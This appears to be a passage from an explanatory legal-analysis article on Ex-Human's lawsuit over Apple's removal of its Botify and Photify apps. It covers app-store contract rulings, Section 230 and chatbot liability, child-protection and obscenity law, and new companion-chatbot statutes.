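Apple removed Botify AI and Photify AI from the App Store, citing "dishonest or fraudulent activity". Around the start of April 2026, Ex-Human sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It wants the release of $500,000 in revenue that it says Apple is withholding, and an injunction restoring the apps. In its complaint, quoted by 9to5Mac, Ex-Human says that "Apple has not identified any particular transactions, user activity or application behavior" behind its decision. According to iClarified, Ex-Human also says that Apple's business development team had classed it as a "high-growth developer", and that Apple denied several appeals without explanation.

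The suit also alleges that Apple wanted to protect Image Playground, its own image generator. Ex-Human says that Photify's removal coincided with Apple's promotion of that tool, and it gave the court side-by-side comparisons of the two products. Even if Apple removed Photify for this reason, that would not explain why it removed Botify, since Image Playground does not offer characters to talk with. AppleInsider called the theory a stretch, given the quality of Apple's product.

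These articles appeared in the first days after the filing, before Apple had to answer in court. Apple did not respond to the San Francisco Business Times, which first reported the story, so the public account of the dispute comes largely from Ex-Human.

Apple seems to have removed Botify and Photify at some point between the winter of 2025–26 and the end of March 2026. Ex-Human's App Store entry for Botify shows an update on 22 January 2026, nearly eleven months after the MIT Technology Review story appeared. Photify's entry shows one on 10 December 2025, according to AppGoblin's *Photify AI*, a page of app statistics. AppleInsider thought Apple had probably acted because of the story, but the dates make that less likely. If the underage characters were the reason, Apple took a long time to act on a widely reported problem.

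Events in January 2026 offer a better explanation, though it is still unproven. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos, and it sometimes put minors in minimal clothing. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups pressed Apple and Google to drop X and Grok. On 27 January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 47 apps in Apple's store that could undress women in photos or put them in minimal clothing. Apple said it removed 28 of them. The report names neither of Ex-Human's apps, but Photify had drawn similar complaints about pictures of real people in revealing outfits.

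On an older, undated App Store page, *Photify AI*, a reviewer writing in Korean asked the company to permit more sexual content in the app, which was rated 12+. The developer replied that nude photos "would make a great feature" but that Apple would probably delete the app for offering them. The app therefore went no further than lingerie photos, and the company had "some nudes" in a separate bot on the messaging service Telegram.

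The reply shows that a store's rules can restrain a company even when the store takes no action. But that restraint is limited, because the company could offer the same kind of material where Apple had no control. Apple didn't control Botify's website either.

Even so, "dishonest or fraudulent activity" would more naturally describe fake reviews, suspicious payments or features hidden from Apple's reviewers than bad moderation. It might also cover a 12+ rating on an app that made lingerie photos, but Apple has not publicly said what it meant.

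### What Apple's contract allows

Ex-Human may struggle to challenge the removal itself, judging by a ruling the same court issued about two weeks before Ex-Human sued. Musi, a music-streaming app that played songs from YouTube, had sued Apple for removing it after complaints from YouTube and the music industry. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the case for good in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

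The outcome of the dispute depended on one clause of Apple's developer contract. It lets Apple stop offering an app "at any time, with or without cause", if it gives the developer notice. The clause then lists situations in which Apple may act on a reasonable belief, for example that an app infringes copyright. Musi argued that this list limited Apple's power, so Apple had to review the complaint and reach a reasonable belief before removing an app. Lee disagreed because the contract introduces the list with the words "without limiting the generality" of the clause, so the situations were examples and Apple needed no cause.

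Musi also relied on California's rule that parties to a contract must deal with each other fairly and in good faith. Lee held that this duty cannot take away a right that the contract expressly gives. Courts make an exception when a contract would otherwise bind only one side, but the exception did not apply because a developer can also withdraw its app whenever it likes.

On this reading, Ex-Human's central complaint, that Apple's explanation was vague, may not matter much. Apple had to send notice, and Ex-Human itself says it did. The contract does not require the notice to contain evidence.

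However, Lee's ruling does not bind other federal trial judges, even in the same court. The clause Lee interpreted is in the part of the contract that covers free apps such as Musi, which made its money from advertising. Apps that sell subscriptions through Apple, as Botify did, come under a separate schedule, so a judge would have to check its wording too.

Musi's case also didn't involve withheld money. An AI-assisted local news story, Hoodline's *Bay Area X-Rated Chatbot Maker Smacks Apple With App Store Lawsuit* (2026), quotes a passage in Apple's contract that lets Apple "withhold payments due to You". A right to hold money during an investigation isn't necessarily a right to keep it, which may be Ex-Human's best argument. By the complaint's figures, the disputed sum is slightly more than the two apps earned in a month.

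The allegation about Image Playground raises another question that Lee did not have to decide. In a footnote, she distinguished an earlier case against PayPal, in which customers had plausibly alleged that the company closed their account solely to benefit their competitors. Ex-Human could argue that its case is closer to that one, with Apple as the competitor, but it would need evidence of Apple's motive. Lee also sanctioned Musi's law firm for alleging, without a factual basis, that Apple had knowingly relied on false evidence, according to Gadget Hacks. According to the same article, another California judge dismissed both contract and antitrust claims from the developer of a video-editing app that Apple had removed.

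### Google Play and uneven enforcement

Both of Ex-Human's apps were still on Google Play when the company sued Apple. This limited the effect of Apple's decision, because most of Botify's mobile users had come through Google. AppGoblin lists about 695,000 installs of the iPhone version, and its undated Google Play entry for Ex-Human shows 1.6 million. These add up to the 2.3 million downloads claimed in the lawsuit, with about 30 per cent coming through Apple.

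Google kept the app, although its published rules applied, if anything, more directly to Botify's photo button than Apple's did. As quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, Google's rules prohibit sexually suggestive poses in which the subject is nude or "minimally clothed". Apple's rule is vaguer, forbidding "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy".

Apple's enforcement was also uneven. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported on searches of both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "adult AI". One result in Apple's store was Adult AI Chat, a companion app with some ready-made characters that looked like teenage or even younger girls. The researchers did not talk with its bots, so they could not say how those characters behaved. But the pictures alone warranted a review, and Apple had let the app into its store. Apple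 removed 15 apps after the researchers and Bloomberg News sent it their findings, and Google removed seven.

This unevenness gives Ex-Human a reasonable argument about fairness. AppleInsider had little sympathy for the company but thought Apple had weakened its own position by keeping X and Grok in the store during the January controversy. But under the Musi ruling, a store that can remove an app without cause also doesn't have to treat all apps alike.

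On 17 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters giving them 28 days to remove 13 face-swapping and nudify apps. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu focused on the in-app payments the stores process and take a cut of, because courts have often held that Section 230 protects app stores from liability for other companies' apps. A California law from 2025 extends liability to businesses that help create or distribute sexually explicit deepfakes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Apple said it had removed three of the apps.

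If courts accept this theory, stores will have a financial reason to look for such apps before anyone complains. It is unclear whether the theory would apply to Botify, because the California law concerns explicit images of real people and the magazine described suggestive pictures and text.

### Section 230 and the Character.AI case

Section 230's protection for user posts does not cover material that a company is even partly responsible for creating or developing. On an ordinary social network the distinction is fairly clear, because users write the posts and the company displays them. O'Donnell pointed out in his newsletter that companion chatbots complicate this, since the service generates the replies itself.

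Legal protection might cover what Botify's users wrote but not what Ex-Human produced. A user wrote the profile of Wednesday Addams, so Ex-Human would have a reasonable claim to protection for hosting it. But Ex-Human's model produced the message calling age-of-consent laws "arbitrary", and Ex-Human had trained that model on conversations it selected. The company also supplied the "hot photo" button and generated the pictures.

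Ex-Human could reply that its model only carried out a user's instructions, much as a word processor does. Courts have protected services that offer neutral tools, even when users do something unlawful with them. This argument is stronger where a user wrote a sexual character and asked it for sexual messages than where a visitor picked a character from the homepage and pressed a button the company had labelled, in which case it is weak. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a service loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A model that writes the offending sentence would seem to do that, but the case involved drop-down menus rather than chatbots.

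Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law, including the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, so a federal prosecutor would not have to settle who wrote the bot's words before bringing a case.

O'Donnell expected a lawsuit against Character.AI to test the question of liability. In October 2024 a mother sued the company, alleging that one of its chatbots had played a part in her 14-year-old son's suicide. The trial was due in November 2026. Character.AI's early defence relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and not on Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product.

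The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with families who had brought similar cases in other states. The case produced no ruling on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words. Conway's order remains useful to people suing companion companies, because a defective design claim can focus on the company's design choices, such as including a photo button or omitting an age check. But the plaintiff must also show an injury, and O'Donnell's story did not identify a user whom the Botify characters had harmed.

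### Images, text and the age of a character

Federal law treats pictures and words differently. The main statute on child sexual abuse material covers photographs and videos of real minors, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an "identifiable minor" in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors have already applied federal law to the use of AI tools. In November 2023 a judge sentenced a North Carolina child psychiatrist to 40 years in prison for using undressing apps on photos of his patients, Fortune (2023) reported.

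An identifiable minor is a recognisable real person who was under 18 when the image was made, or whose picture as a minor was used to make it. Ortega, Watson and Brown were all adults in February 2025, so images made then would not meet the first condition. The second could matter for actresses who became famous as children. If someone had uploaded a still of Watson at 12 as a character's reference picture, a prosecutor could argue that her image as a minor had been used. It is less clear whether childhood photos in a model's training data would be enough. Nobody outside Ex-Human knows which pictures were used to make these bots.

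The images would also have to show sexually explicit conduct, which the statute defines as sexual acts or a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area. Suggestive pictures of a character in lingerie will often not meet that definition, although courts have held that an image can meet it even if the subject is clothed.

A separate statute covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, cartoons and computer images. The minor need not exist, so a fictional schoolgirl can qualify. Congress passed it in 2003, after the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The court reasoned that such images can be made without abusing a real child, so the First Amendment gives them more protection unless they are obscene. Obscenity, too, requires more than suggestiveness. For most purposes, the material must appeal to a sexual interest that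 the community considers unhealthy, be patently offensive and have no serious value.

Both statutes apply only to visual material. Sexual role-play in text falls under general obscenity law, which prosecutors can use against writing alone but seldom do. Thomas Arthur, a Texas man, ran a website that charged for access to written stories about the sexual abuse of children, many by other authors. He received a 40-year sentence in 2021, and an appeals court upheld most of his convictions the next year. Those stories were far more explicit than anything the magazine quoted from Botify. Laws against enticing minors don't cover role-play with a fictional underage character, because they require a real child or someone the offender believes to be one.

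A character's stated age therefore matters much less in American law than in Botify's rules. The published messages were clearly unacceptable on a site that banned underage characters, but they were not necessarily criminal.

The actresses may have their own claims, regardless of the characters' ages. California lets people sue a business that knowingly uses their likeness without consent to sell something. Ex-Human could again argue that users made the bots, but it had put those bots on its homepage and advertised chats with "real people". The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, helps the actresses less. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't apply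 to most lingerie pictures.

### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, and it must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

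The sexual-content rule depends only on the user's age, so it does not cover an adult chatting with a character in ninth grade, which is the situation O'Donnell tested. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a response to signs of self-harm and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it also has no rule about how old a character may be.

Lawmakers had reason to begin with young users, because the best-known lawsuits involved teenagers and a rule that protects children is easier to defend in court than one that restricts what adults may read or write. A ban on every sexual conversation with a fictional minor would face a First Amendment challenge, at least where the text is not obscene. A narrower law could require companies to enforce the age limits they advertise. Regulators may not need a new law for that, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main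 US consumer-protection agency, can already act against companies that deceive their customers.

The FTC's interest in companion chatbots has also focused on users. In January 2025 technology-ethics groups asked it to act against Replika, alleging that the app's design misled people into unhealthy attachments. That September the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their chatbots and protected children. Ex-Human was not among them. No regulator is publicly known to have acted against the company over the Botify characters, and no court is known to have ruled on them. The only lawsuit that followed is one Ex-Human filed against Apple.
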